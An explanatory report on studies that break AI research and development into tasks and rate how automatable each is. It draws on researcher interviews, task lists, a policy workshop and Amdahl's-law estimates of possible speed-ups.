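# How Interviews and Task Lists Rate AI Research Work by Automatability

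## Breaking AI research into tasks and rating them

AI research and development is the work of designing, building, training, testing and improving AI systems. It includes research, such as deciding which idea to try, and engineering, such as writing the code to try it. Since 2024, several groups have divided this work into tasks and judged each task's automatability, which is how much of it AI could do without a person. Automatability differs from how much people use AI for the task today, because cost, habit or company rules may keep them from using a system that could do it.

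AI systems that could do most of the work of improving AI systems might speed up their own development, perhaps a great deal, so forecasters want to know how near that point is. So far they mostly rely on indirect measures. In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from the research institute Epoch AI, Denain, Kwon and Ho object that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks AI can finish. A list of what researchers do would at least show which parts of the job such measurements cover.

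### One turn of the research cycle

A small AI research project might test whether a language model can work well enough with a form of attention that needs less computation. Attention is the step in which the model compares each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) with the other tokens to determine which are relevant to it. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 10,000 tokens needs up to 100 million. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others. Comparing each token with 500 others reduces the total to 5 million, but nobody knows in advance how much worse the model will perform.

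In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) used a version of this project as a sample test in interviews with eight AI researchers. The task was to add sparse attention to an existing program and its trained model, fine-tune the model (train it a little further so that it adjusts) and measure its performance.

An AI research project starts with choosing a question. For example, a researcher notices that long documents take too much compute to process, reads what others have tried, and decides to work on attention. She then plans the experiment, deciding which tokens to keep, how large a model to test on, what to compare it with, and how large a loss of quality would make her drop the idea. She writes the code, fixes it when it crashes, runs the experiment on a cluster of chips, and watches for problems. If the new model is faster and just as good on short texts but worse on long ones, she has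 to work out whether the cause is a bug, too little fine-tuning, or the method itself. Finally, she reports to her colleagues, who decide whether to try the idea at a larger scale.

The steps rarely happen in order. Owen describes the cycle as recursive, with a bug or a surprising result starting a smaller round of hypothesis and experiment inside the larger one. This makes the work hard to divide into tasks, because an hour spent on the long-text problem counts as debugging if the cause is a bug and as analysis otherwise, and the researcher doesn't know which until the hour is over.

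### Why economists rate tasks, and how well it has worked

Economists who study automation treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Technology has transformed the work of secretaries and software engineers without eliminating either job, and rating whole occupations misses that. Rating tasks instead of occupations also changes estimates of how many jobs are at risk. An earlier literature review by Epoch AI compares two well-known estimates. In 2013, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers whether 70 whole occupations could be automated, extrapolated to the rest, and put about half of US employment at high risk. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues redid the estimate using individual tasks and got 9% across OECD countries. The two figures cover different countries, but the reviewers found that task-based studies typically put a smaller share of jobs at high risk.

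The standard source of tasks is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US database of occupations and the tasks and skills each one involves. A recent version listed 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, plus some 2,000 broader "work activities" that occupations share. These activities can be too broad for a single rating to fit every occupation that shares them. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies both to casino cashiers, who hand over money in person, and to online merchants, who do everything by computer.

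Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn*, built one of the first AI-specific ratings on this database. Crowd workers rated 2,069 work activities for "suitability for machine learning" by scoring their agreement with 23 statements about each activity on a five-point scale. Among occupations, concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9, and massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78. Scores varied much less between occupations (a standard deviation of 0.11) than between tasks (0.31), because high- and low-scoring tasks average out within a job. Few if any occupations consisted entirely of suitable tasks, so the economists expected firms to redesign jobs more often than eliminate them. The rubric covers technical feasibility but not cost, law or custom.

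Five years later, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues wrote a rubric for large language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They count a task as exposed if a model could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, with no loss of quality. They label a task E1 if a chat window alone would be enough, E2 if someone would first have to build further software around the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied the labels. About 15% of tasks were rated E1. Adding E2 raised the share to 47% by the human ratings and 56% by GPT-4's.

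People and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1. But each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters labeling at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 on the looser question of whether a task was exposed at all (E1 or E2). So the raters agreed much more about which tasks a language model could help with at all than about which it could speed up on its own.

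Up to 2024, such ratings had predicted poorly. According to Owen, ratings of task features and a rival method that matches task descriptions to patents explained perhaps 1 to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages during earlier waves of automation. The AI-specific ratings also hardly agreed with one another. When Epoch AI compared several of them across occupations, the closest pair shared 8% of their variance, and the others were uncorrelated.

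Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, compared exposure ratings with surveys from August 2025 to May 2026 that asked American workers whether they used generative AI on the job. Across 141 occupations, the Eloundou ratings correlated 0.73 with reported use, which is high for labels from 2023. Some of that correlation may reflect computer work in general, because in *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) the link between exposure and AI use shrank by about a third once the analysis controlled for three other workplace technologies.

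Knowing who will use AI is not enough to predict what will happen to the work. Dominski and colleagues found no detectable change in total employment or unemployment between early 2023 and early 2026 in the occupations whose exposure had risen most. They did find fewer workers under 30 in those occupations, but they don't claim that AI was the cause. Use also lags far behind the ratings. A March 2026 labor-market study by the AI company Anthropic used the Eloundou ratings to estimate that language models could in theory be applied to 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but found that its own model, Claude, covered only 33% in practice.

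These tests provide little information about AI research in particular. The nearest O*NET occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks, the first of which is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". As Epoch AI points out, that describes almost everything an AI engineer does. In the Eloundou results, occupations that rely on programming and writing tended to have high exposure, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tended to have low exposure. An AI researcher needs all four skills, so a single score for the occupation averages out the most important contrast, which is between these two pairs of skills.

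A finer list would help with this but wouldn't fix every weakness of the method. Eloundou and colleagues concede that a job may depend on skills that no task list captures. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI's impact on work. They concluded that focusing narrowly on tasks may overstate the effect on occupations, because doing a job well also involves adapting and contributing in ways outside the listed tasks.

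### What can differ between two "automatable" tasks

It is often unclear which kind of automation a rating refers to. Under full automation, AI does the whole task. For example, a researcher asks for sparse attention, and an agent (an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor and a terminal) returns working, tested code. Under partial automation, the person still does the task, but faster. For example, a researcher writes the new function herself with AI suggestions, in three hours instead of six. Economists add a third form, deskilling, in which AI lets a less experienced person do the task. The Eloundou threshold, halving the time a task takes, doesn't distinguish between these cases.

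Three properties of the tasks themselves come up repeatedly in studies of AI research.

Checkability is how easily and reliably a person or machine can tell whether the result of a task is right. A timer can show in minutes whether the sparse version runs faster. Confirming that the code implements the intended pattern takes tests or a careful reading. It may take months to learn whether attention was the right thing to work on. Checking can cancel much of the time saved by automation. If an agent writes in ten minutes what would have taken a person six hours, but the person needs five hours to verify it, the saving is under an hour. Measurement also matters earlier, when a model learns the task. One of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' criteria for suitability is that a task's outputs can be measured well enough for a machine to learn from them. They also noted that if machines take the measurable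 tasks, the work left to people becomes harder to evaluate.

The second property is compute, which is of two kinds. Experiment compute is the computing power used by a research task's training runs and tests. Fine-tuning a small model with sparse attention might occupy one machine for an afternoon, while training a large model from scratch to see whether the idea works at scale could occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Faster coding shortens neither run. Agent compute is the computing power used to run the AI that does the task, as it reads the program, writes changes and tries again after each failure. A laboratory may draw both from the same stock of chips, in which case running more agents leaves less compute for experiments.

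Research judgment, often called research taste, means choosing which problems, ideas and next steps are worth pursuing and deciding what results mean. In the example, researchers use it when they decide to look at attention, and later when they decide whether the loss on long texts rules out the idea or can be fixed. People disagree about how well AI can do this, so Epoch AI divided such tasks more finely in its own list. The three properties are also related, because judgments are usually hard to check, and choosing the right experiment matters more when experiments cost more.

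### Why half the hours is not half the problem

Suppose the tasks of a project follow one another and take a total time T, and AI brings a share p of that time to zero. The time left is (1 − p)T, so the project goes faster by a factor of

T / ((1 − p)T) = 1 / (1 − p).

Automating the tasks that take up half of a project's time makes the project at most 2 times as fast. Automating 80% of the time makes it at most 5 times as fast, 90% 10 times and 95% 20 times, so most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks. If AI only speeds up a share p of the time by a factor s, the project goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, tripling the speed of half the work makes the whole project 1.5 times as fast.

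This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first applied to programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic ran into a clear example of it when Claude began producing more code and human review became the constraint.

Working hours can also be misleading because they leave out waiting. Suppose the sparse attention project takes ten days, with five spent on coding and debugging, three on planning and reading results, and two on waiting for runs to finish. Coding takes up five of the researcher's eight working days, or 62.5% of her hours, so automating it would appear to give a speed-up of about 2.7. But if coding time fell to zero, the project would still take five days, a speed-up of 2. If checking the agent's code added a day, the speed-up would be about 1.7.

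The bound holds only if the project keeps the same tasks in the same amounts. When code takes almost no effort to write, a researcher may test eight variants instead of using her judgment to pick one. The gain could exceed the bound if enough chips are available, but most of it disappears if the variants have to queue for the same cluster. One of Owen's interviewees similarly warned that the overall effect could be much larger or much smaller than an estimate based on hours.

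### Four kinds of evidence

Studies of automatability in AI research draw on interviews, task lists that their authors score themselves, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure) and, since 2026, the work records of AI companies. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the laboratories. That is a fair point, but it leaves outsiders relying on companies to describe their own progress.

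| Kind of study | What it actually observes | What readers must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Researchers' accounts of their work and their expectations of AI | Whether AI can do the tasks |
| Authored task lists | The authors' ratings of tasks they have named | Whether the list matches the work, and whether other raters would agree |
| Benchmarks | AI performance on fixed tasks with a set scoring procedure | Performance on untidy work that has no such procedure |
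| Company work records | Tasks that staff handed to AI, and how far the AI got | Performance on tasks that staff kept for themselves |

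## Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with eight researchers

By 2024, surveys had shown that AI researchers' forecasts of when AI could do their jobs ranged from years to centuries, but the dates alone didn't explain the disagreement. Two people who answer 2030 and 2100 may agree about which tasks are hard and differ only on how soon AI will manage them, or they may disagree about the work itself. To find out, Owen interviewed eight researchers about their daily work, which parts of it AI might take over in the next five years, and what they thought of tests meant to detect such a change. He published the results in August 2024.

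The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, paid for the study. AISI wanted to learn why researchers' predictions differ and how they would evaluate the relevant abilities, according to its short notice *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*.

### Who took part and what Owen asked

Owen invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience. He looked for people who worked on model architectures and algorithms, on improving models after their main training, or on building large models. He found candidates through recent papers, existing contacts and referrals.

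Four of the eight had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in prominent open-source projects, three mainly by training models and one by evaluating finished ones. The other four did research on architectures and algorithms, post-training improvements or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Only three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories, which forecasters most want to know about. Two worked on open-source efforts, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Six did mostly hands-on technical work, and two mostly managed others.

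The interviews were semi-structured and took about an hour each. Owen had a fixed list of topics but could follow up on the answers. He set aside 10 to 20 minutes for the researcher's daily work, 10 to 20 for predictions about automation, 20 to 40 for two sample tests, and 5 to 20 for testing in general. Across all eight interviews, he allotted at most 160 minutes to direct questions about which tasks AI could automate.

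Owen then used thematic analysis, a method from qualitative social science in which a researcher labels passages, groups the labels into themes and notes who raised each one. He started with the answers to individual questions, then went over the material again to add what came out of follow-ups. He doesn't mention a second person labeling the same answers, so it's hard to know whether another reader would have found the same themes. The questions were open-ended, so if he counted four people raising a problem, the other four may have thought it unimportant or just talked about something else.

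Owen suggests that eight interviews give a sense of how opinions differ and even of which are more common. Eight interviews can reveal disagreements, but they are too few to establish what most researchers think. Even if he had picked the eight at random, a view held by six of them could be held by between about 35% and 97% of all researchers (a 95% confidence interval). He recruited through contacts and referrals, which makes the sample less likely to be representative. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a smaller interview study that also recruited through professional networks, warns that its participants best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Owen gives no such warning, although his participants did disagree with one another.

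### Eight tasks and their ratings

Owen started from the loop of designing, running and analyzing experiments described in the paper on MLAgentBench, an early benchmark of machine learning work. The participants' accounts fitted this loop, which he divided into eight tasks. He rated each task as easier to automate, harder to automate or unclear.

| Stage | Task | Rating | Owen's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
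| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning: choosing a research direction, thinking of improvements | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas; takes little dedicated time but is crucial to a project's productivity |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning: planning experiments, adapting ideas, setting priorities | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is; people already delegate some of it, as when a student carries out an adviser's idea |
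| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering: writing a first working version, creating a dataset | Easier | Coding assistants will probably keep improving; the work often takes a lot of time |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering: making a system faster or able to run at large scale, improving a dataset | Unclear | Existing AI had made unclear progress; opinions on its reasoning and reliability were mixed; partial automation would help |
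| Designing experiments | Debugging: reproducing errors, finding their causes, fixing them | Easier | Fixing even simple or familiar errors is valuable; fixes are easier to verify, so reliability matters less |
| Running experiments | Organizing distributed training: allocating compute, submitting jobs, investigating network and hardware problems | Unclear | Training data lacks many of the details, which may or may not be a major obstacle; the work varies a lot by role |
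| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs: checking logs, detecting and fixing problems | Easier | Often repetitive and time-consuming, though it may need high reliability |
| Analyzing results | Analyzing results: interpreting outcomes, working out why a system behaves as it does | Harder | Needs deep reasoning about new situations, and high reliability |

Owen sets no threshold for his ratings, such as the halving of task time in Eloundou and colleagues' rubric, so "easier" only means easier than other tasks in the table. He also doesn't say whether a rating refers to full or partial automation.

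Adding sparse attention to a model for the first time is prototype engineering, while rewriting the code to run twice as fast once the idea works is performance engineering. Performance engineering may be hard for AI even though speed is easy to measure, because fast code can depend on unpublished knowledge. The participant Owen labels P1 described having to reverse-engineer a chip's design to write faster programs for it.

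The distinction between high-level and detailed planning partly follows how research groups already divide the work, with an adviser suggesting a topic and a student working out the experiments. If people can hand detailed planning to a junior colleague, perhaps they could hand it to an AI system too, but the participants disagreed about this.

Detailed planning is rated "unclear" because of a disagreement about whether the work is routine, and distributed training because Owen couldn't tell how much the missing training data would matter. So the rating is not a middle score, and either task could turn out to be easy.

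All three "easier" ratings rest partly on how much time the task takes or how valuable it would be to automate. These are good reasons to want automation, but they aren't evidence that AI can do the task. The rest of the case for prototype engineering is a forecast that coding assistants will probably keep improving.

Owen rated the eight tasks himself, based on participants' answers about which parts of their own work seemed especially suitable or unsuitable for automation. For some tasks, these answers gave him a lot of evidence. All eight participants expected coding and debugging to be easier for AI than creating hypotheses or analyzing results, so the contrast between these tasks doesn't depend much on his judgment.

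The two tasks under running experiments, organizing runs and monitoring them, have much weaker support. Only two participants distinguished between them. P4 kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and their schedule, and P5 described launching batches of experiments and making sure none failed because of a cluster fault. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned either as a separate task. Owen also writes that it's unclear whether partly automating monitoring would even help, so the "easier" rating deserves less weight for monitoring than for debugging.

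Participants often mentioned two other activities that have no rating. Six stressed communication, mostly informal conversations within a project, and seven mentioned studying other people's work by reading papers or code. The lack of a rating for reading is a gap, since reading is an obvious use for a language model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 proposal for tracking this automation, still roughly follows the workflow, and Owen also gave feedback on the much longer task list that Epoch AI published that year.

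### Planning is quick and engineering is slow

Six participants stressed how much a project depends on planning. P3 explained that the choice of topic matters so much because an unimportant topic makes the rest of the project unimportant too. But Owen concluded from participants' descriptions of their work that planning takes little time of its own. He was cautious about this conclusion because planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments, and he couldn't say exactly how long it takes.

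All eight researchers described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. P3 expected to need about five rounds of debugging to implement UL2, a fairly complex method for training language models. P6 said that most jobs in AI combine research with engineering, and that people who do no engineering almost always manage people who do.

Owen's two accounts of the study differ slightly on how central engineering was to the researchers' work. In the full version, it was a core part "in most cases", and senior people spent less time on it as they moved into management. In the web summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), it was a core part in all cases, even for senior people. The full version seems more plausible because two of the eight researchers mainly managed others.

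The exact share of time spent on planning and analysis matters because of Amdahl's law. If they take up 10% of a project's time, automating everything else makes the project at most 10 times as fast, but if they take up 30%, the limit is about 3.3 times. Both percentages fit the description "quick compared with engineering", so we can't tell from the interviews which limit is closer to the truth.

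Owen relied on his participants' estimates instead of measuring their time. He acknowledges that the estimates were approximate and speculative, and suggests that a later study could use screen recordings. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Their software would use AI to sort what appears on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, and reviewing AI output. This would avoid some problems of self-reports, which may not match objective measures of output and can shift as people get used to a tool. But Chan and colleagues admit that it would miss time spent thinking about a problem away from the computer. It would therefore probably undercount planning, the task whose length is most in doubt.

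### What the participants thought stood in the way

Owen sorted the limitations participants saw in AI into five categories. For each, he noted how many of the people who raised it expected it to shrink substantially within five years.

| Obstacle | Participants who raised it | Of them, expected substantial improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Long-context reasoning | 3 | 1 |
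| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

All four people who discussed reliability worried that checking AI's work might use up the time AI saves. P2 found that errors in AI-written code took time to fix, and that AI explained its code less well than a human engineer would.

P5 raised a problem more specific to research. If an agent implements a method from a paper and reports that it failed, the researcher doesn't know whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Suppose a laboratory has an agent test 100 ideas, half of which are good, and the agent implements 80% of them correctly. If a faulty implementation always makes an idea look bad, 40 of the 50 good ideas succeed and 10 appear to fail, along with all 50 bad ones. One in six of the apparent failures is then a good idea, and the laboratory can only find it by checking the code or repeating the test.

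Open-ended planning means deciding what to do when the instructions give only a goal. In P6's example, a model scores 75% on a test and the agent must raise the score to 80% by whatever means it can find. P6 expected such tasks to become much more common and thought them harder to automate than well-specified ones.

Long-context reasoning is the ability to use a large amount of material at once, such as all of a project's code. By 2024, companies were advertising models that could take in millions of tokens. P2 objected that fitting a whole codebase into a model's input doesn't mean the model can make good use of it.

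Participants used "deep reasoning" to mean things like foreseeing how a design decision in one part of a system affects the others. P1 gave the example of finding a way to program AI chips that suits both the hardware and most of what researchers want to do with it. P1 thought GPT-4's reasoning was too shallow for this.

The last obstacle is novelty, because AI does worse on tasks far from its training data. P6 mentioned training methods that work only at very large scales, which AI couldn't have learned about from experiments with small models. Little is published about some other work, even though it isn't new. P5 spent a lot of time on problems in large computing clusters that researchers would rarely describe in a paper.

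Open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty mostly affect creating hypotheses and analyzing results, which helps explain why Owen rated high-level planning and analysis as harder. Nobody who raised deep reasoning or novelty expected a big improvement within five years, but only two people raised each, and they were judging 2024 models.

Participants also had practical objections that would apply even to a capable system. Three thought that agents might need so much compute that laboratories would rather use it for experiments and larger models. They were less worried about problems such as connecting AI to a company's code, which they expected people to solve.

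Two participants said that researchers need to know the details of an implementation themselves. P8, who felt most strongly about this, said that people who write the code for something new notice every decision they make, and later use that knowledge to debug the system and interpret its results. If P8 is right, prototype engineering could be easy to automate and still not worth handing over completely. A researcher could study the agent's code afterwards, but that would take up some of the time saved.

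### Reactions to two sample evaluations

The longest part of the interview concerned two evaluations that other researchers were developing for AI agents. One was the sparse attention task described earlier, and the other required an agent to fix a concurrency bug in a machine learning program that used CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. A CUDA program can place operations in several queues, called streams, which the chip may process at the same time. If an operation in one stream reads a value before another stream has finished writing it, the program can produce wrong results, sometimes only on certain runs.

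Owen chose these tasks because they were closer to real research than data science competitions. They were too hard for the AI systems of mid-2024 but easier than an unsolved research problem. He asked participants how much their work would change if an agent could do this kind of task on its own, and how well the sample tasks represented that work. Their answers are conditional, so a participant could expect such an agent to have a large effect and still doubt that anyone would build it soon.

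Five of the eight predicted that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would significantly speed up AI research. P4 estimated that it would automate 60% of their time. Removing that time would make their work 2.5 times as fast. P8 thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Saving three days on a 60-day project, for example, would make the work about 1.05 times as fast.

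Part of this gap comes from differences between jobs. P4 had recently spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, so the sample task closely matched their own project. The 60% figure is some evidence about P4's job at the time, but we have little reason to apply it to AI research in general. P8 thought this piece of coding was not very complex and that real projects depend on harder work.

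Six of the eight researchers expected a meaningful speed-up for debugging, though most were reluctant to give numbers. P3 gave one, guessing that debugging takes about 70% of coding time if it includes everything after the code first fails. The effect on a whole job would be smaller, because coding is only part of it. If coding takes half of someone's hours, debugging takes 35% of them, and automating all of the debugging would make the person about 1.5 times as fast.

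The main doubt was about which bugs an agent could fix. The sample bug was clear and reproducible. P8 said help would be far more useful when a program runs without an error message but gives mathematically wrong results. Three participants thought that explicit errors might be easier to debug than this sort of unexpected behavior. Three also thought that help with fairly easy bugs could make a significant difference, because simple errors still interrupt people's work.

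The two participants who were most pessimistic about automation in the next five years also doubted that solving these evaluations would speed up research much. Owen infers that they may have expected AI to improve about as much as the others did, but disagreed about how useful the improvement would be. Two people are too few to establish how common this view is.

Participants suggested ways to improve the tests. Five suggested measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools, and three worried that tests of autonomous agents might fail to track real automation. Four wanted more variation in the tasks, so that a system couldn't do well just because one example resembled its training data. Two wanted more attention to reliability, for example by comparing an agent's average result with its best. P5 proposed dividing the sparse attention task into perhaps 15 steps and scoring each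 separately, which could show partial progress long before an agent finished the whole task.

### The five-year predictions

The participants made predictions for the period to about 2029, and most stressed that they had little confidence in them. Two were extremely optimistic and expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Judging by how these two said they spent their time, such agents could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. Two expected AI to help with routine programming and have only a modest effect on research.

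All eight researchers agreed that automation would concentrate on engineering, a question the surveys had left open. They largely agreed about which tasks were hard, but disagreed about when AI would manage even the easier ones and how much partial automation would help.

P1 thought that as long as a person stays in charge and AI only helps, AI would improve productivity by 20 to 50% at most, and that even this was optimistic. A 50% gain in productivity means doing the same work in two-thirds of the time. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a later Epoch AI report, summarizes seven studies of AI in software engineering. Six found gains of 20 to 70% in speed or output, and one, arguably the most thorough, found a 20% slowdown. P1's range seems reasonable given that evidence, though the studies covered software engineering in general, not AI research.

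The researchers formed these beliefs in 2024, when GPT-4 was still a natural point of comparison. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to company figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). That is closer to what the two optimists expected than to the other six predictions, but it doesn't prove the optimists right, because the figure doesn't measure the share of a researcher's working time.

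The broad order that all eight expected has held so far. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still set the higher-level research direction, although agents designed every experiment in one Anthropic project. AI has not mastered all of the engineering either. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

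## Later interviews and an expert workshop

Owen asked researchers which parts of their work AI might take over. The research organization Forethought asked five researchers to assume that AI could already do all of it and say what would still slow them down. It published the answers in March 2025, after Owen's study, but the interviews took place in March 2024, so these researchers knew no more about later AI systems than Owen's participants did.

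### What would stay slow if AI did all the work

All five worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies. In the scenario, 30 AI copies with the same skills replace each employee, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, so the company has 900 times as much mental labor. The copies run on extra chips, so they don't use the company's chips for experiments, which remain as scarce as before and increase only at the usual rate.

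Each researcher picked a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would take in the scenario. The interviewers then asked how quickly AI would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years.

Most of the researchers expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint. One said it already was, because experiments were queuing for chips. In the ten-day sparse attention project described earlier, two days went on waiting for runs. If the human work took almost no time, the project would still take two days, a speed-up of 5, unless the copies could manage with fewer or smaller runs.

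Forethought summarizes the answers in two lists. One gives the bottlenecks, which are compute for large experiments, the time experiments take to run, and the collection of real-world data. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments in parallel, but a researcher who needs one result to design the next experiment still has to wait for it. Real-world data came up for fields such as robotics, where researchers have to test a machine in the world to learn whether a method works.

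The possible gains are better experiment design, fewer subtle bugs, better use of people and chips, faster analysis of results, and quicker iteration on ideas. Interviewers suggested the first three if the researcher hadn't already raised them, so we can't tell how many of the five researchers would have thought of those three themselves.

The table gives their estimates as multiples of normal speed. The columns on bugs and design refer only to the experimental part of a project.

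| Researcher | One past project | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better experiment design | Better use of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than removing bugs | About the same as removing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | Little effect |
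| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.05 |

Forethought gives the overall range as 2 to 20 times as fast, although the first researcher's estimate was only 1.5 times, with three years of progress taking two. Even 20 is far below 900. But these are guesses about a situation nobody had seen, and averaging five of them would not make them more reliable.

The researchers' reasons are more useful than their numbers. On experiment design, one argued that good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case choosing better could help a great deal. The two disagree about how much research judgment can improve, and they could still disagree about this even if everyone agreed that AI could match human judgment.

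They also said that the value of automated coding depends on the size of the experiment. Small experiments take longer to code than to run, so faster coding would allow many more of them. It would help less with large experiments, because most of the time goes to running them and researchers have usually fixed the bugs at a smaller scale. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

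The scenario assumes full automation, so the interviews provide no evidence about which tasks AI can do. That evidence has to come from people who discussed how automation might arrive.

### Coding first, choosing ideas last

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks would follow.

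None of the 14 main questions involved going through a list of tasks. Participants brought up tasks while describing the future, so their comments are less systematic than Owen's material.

Seventeen participants described a similar path, which Field and colleagues divide into three stages. First, AI tools speed up researchers but need close supervision. Then AI handles parts of a project by itself while people set the direction. Finally, AI carries out whole research cycles. Coding comes first on this path, and one laboratory researcher thought that a model very good at coding would already be nearly good enough for machine learning research. The boundaries between the stages are vague. For example, another laboratory researcher's example of the first stage was a tool that makes coding 5 times as fast, while their example of the second was one that makes it "three to five times" as fast.

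Many of the other participants had reservations about the strong claim that coding is nearly enough. Fifteen participants, both optimists and skeptics, distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Some called the missing ability creativity or research taste. Two were more specific, arguing that AI can easily produce many ideas but can't tell the good ones from the bad.

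An AI system that generates ideas easily but judges them poorly can use up a lot of experiment compute. Suppose it proposes 1,000 ideas, 10 of which would work, and judges each one correctly 90% of the time. It keeps 9 of the good ideas but also 99 of the bad ones, so the laboratory has to run 108 experiments to find 9 improvements.

A PhD student gave two reasons why training might not fix this. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, but most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to recognize the exceptional ideas in advance, so there are few reliable labels to train on.

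A July 2025 workshop produced a similar order. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, held the closed-door meeting over a day and a half with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange the work on a ladder, with tasks that seem harder to automate higher up. These tasks also tend to take longer and require more experience and background information.

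| Rung | Examples | Benchmarks known to the authors in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software and hardware engineering | Coding, debugging, optimizing performance, managing computing clusters, designing chips | Several |
| 2. Conducting experiments | Implementing them, gathering data, analysis | A few |
| 3. Ideation | Proposing experiments, working out what to conclude from them | None |
| 4. Strategy and leadership | Setting directions, choosing priorities, coordinating the work | None |

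Toner and colleagues concede that the rungs overlap, since designing a new software system can be harder than running a simple experiment. They put analysis itself on the second rung and drawing conclusions from it on the third, whereas Owen rated all analysis as harder to automate.

They have more trouble matching Owen's categories to jobs. They assign "designing experiments" to research scientists and "analyzing results" to research engineers. But Owen's "designing experiments" consists of writing, optimizing and debugging code, which they elsewhere assign to engineers. They also list interpreting unexpected results as a task for scientists. Anyone who relied on the category names alone would assign the coding to the wrong job.

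The workshop report identifies another source of difficulty that can affect tasks on any rung. A task is "messy" if its instructions are imprecise, it requires a lot of background knowledge, it involves other people or changing systems, or its success is hard to measure. Debugging, for example, is fairly clean when someone can reproduce the bug, but messy when the task is to find out why a training run performs slightly worse than last month's and several teams have changed the code since.

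Participants gave some evidence from practice. A successful machine learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. He had picked those tasks as suitable for AI, and we don't know how it would have done on the rest. An employee of an AI company was using internal tools to create about a thousand environments for training future models, many more than he could have made himself. The number doesn't show how useful each environment was.

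### Milestones and the argument over recursion

Field and colleagues also asked interviewees what would signal that AI was about to transform AI research. Coding came up most often, in eight interviews. One professor suggested that a model able to write 10,000 lines of code without an error could rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Others wanted a demonstration, such as an AI system training a 7-billion-parameter model with very little human help, even if it couldn't do so reliably.

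Two proposals tested judgment more directly. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models improve at evaluating research ideas, including in areas whose papers they had not been trained on. A PhD student wanted an AI system to propose a new post-training method and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters. The second test would be much more expensive, but it would show whether the idea was good.

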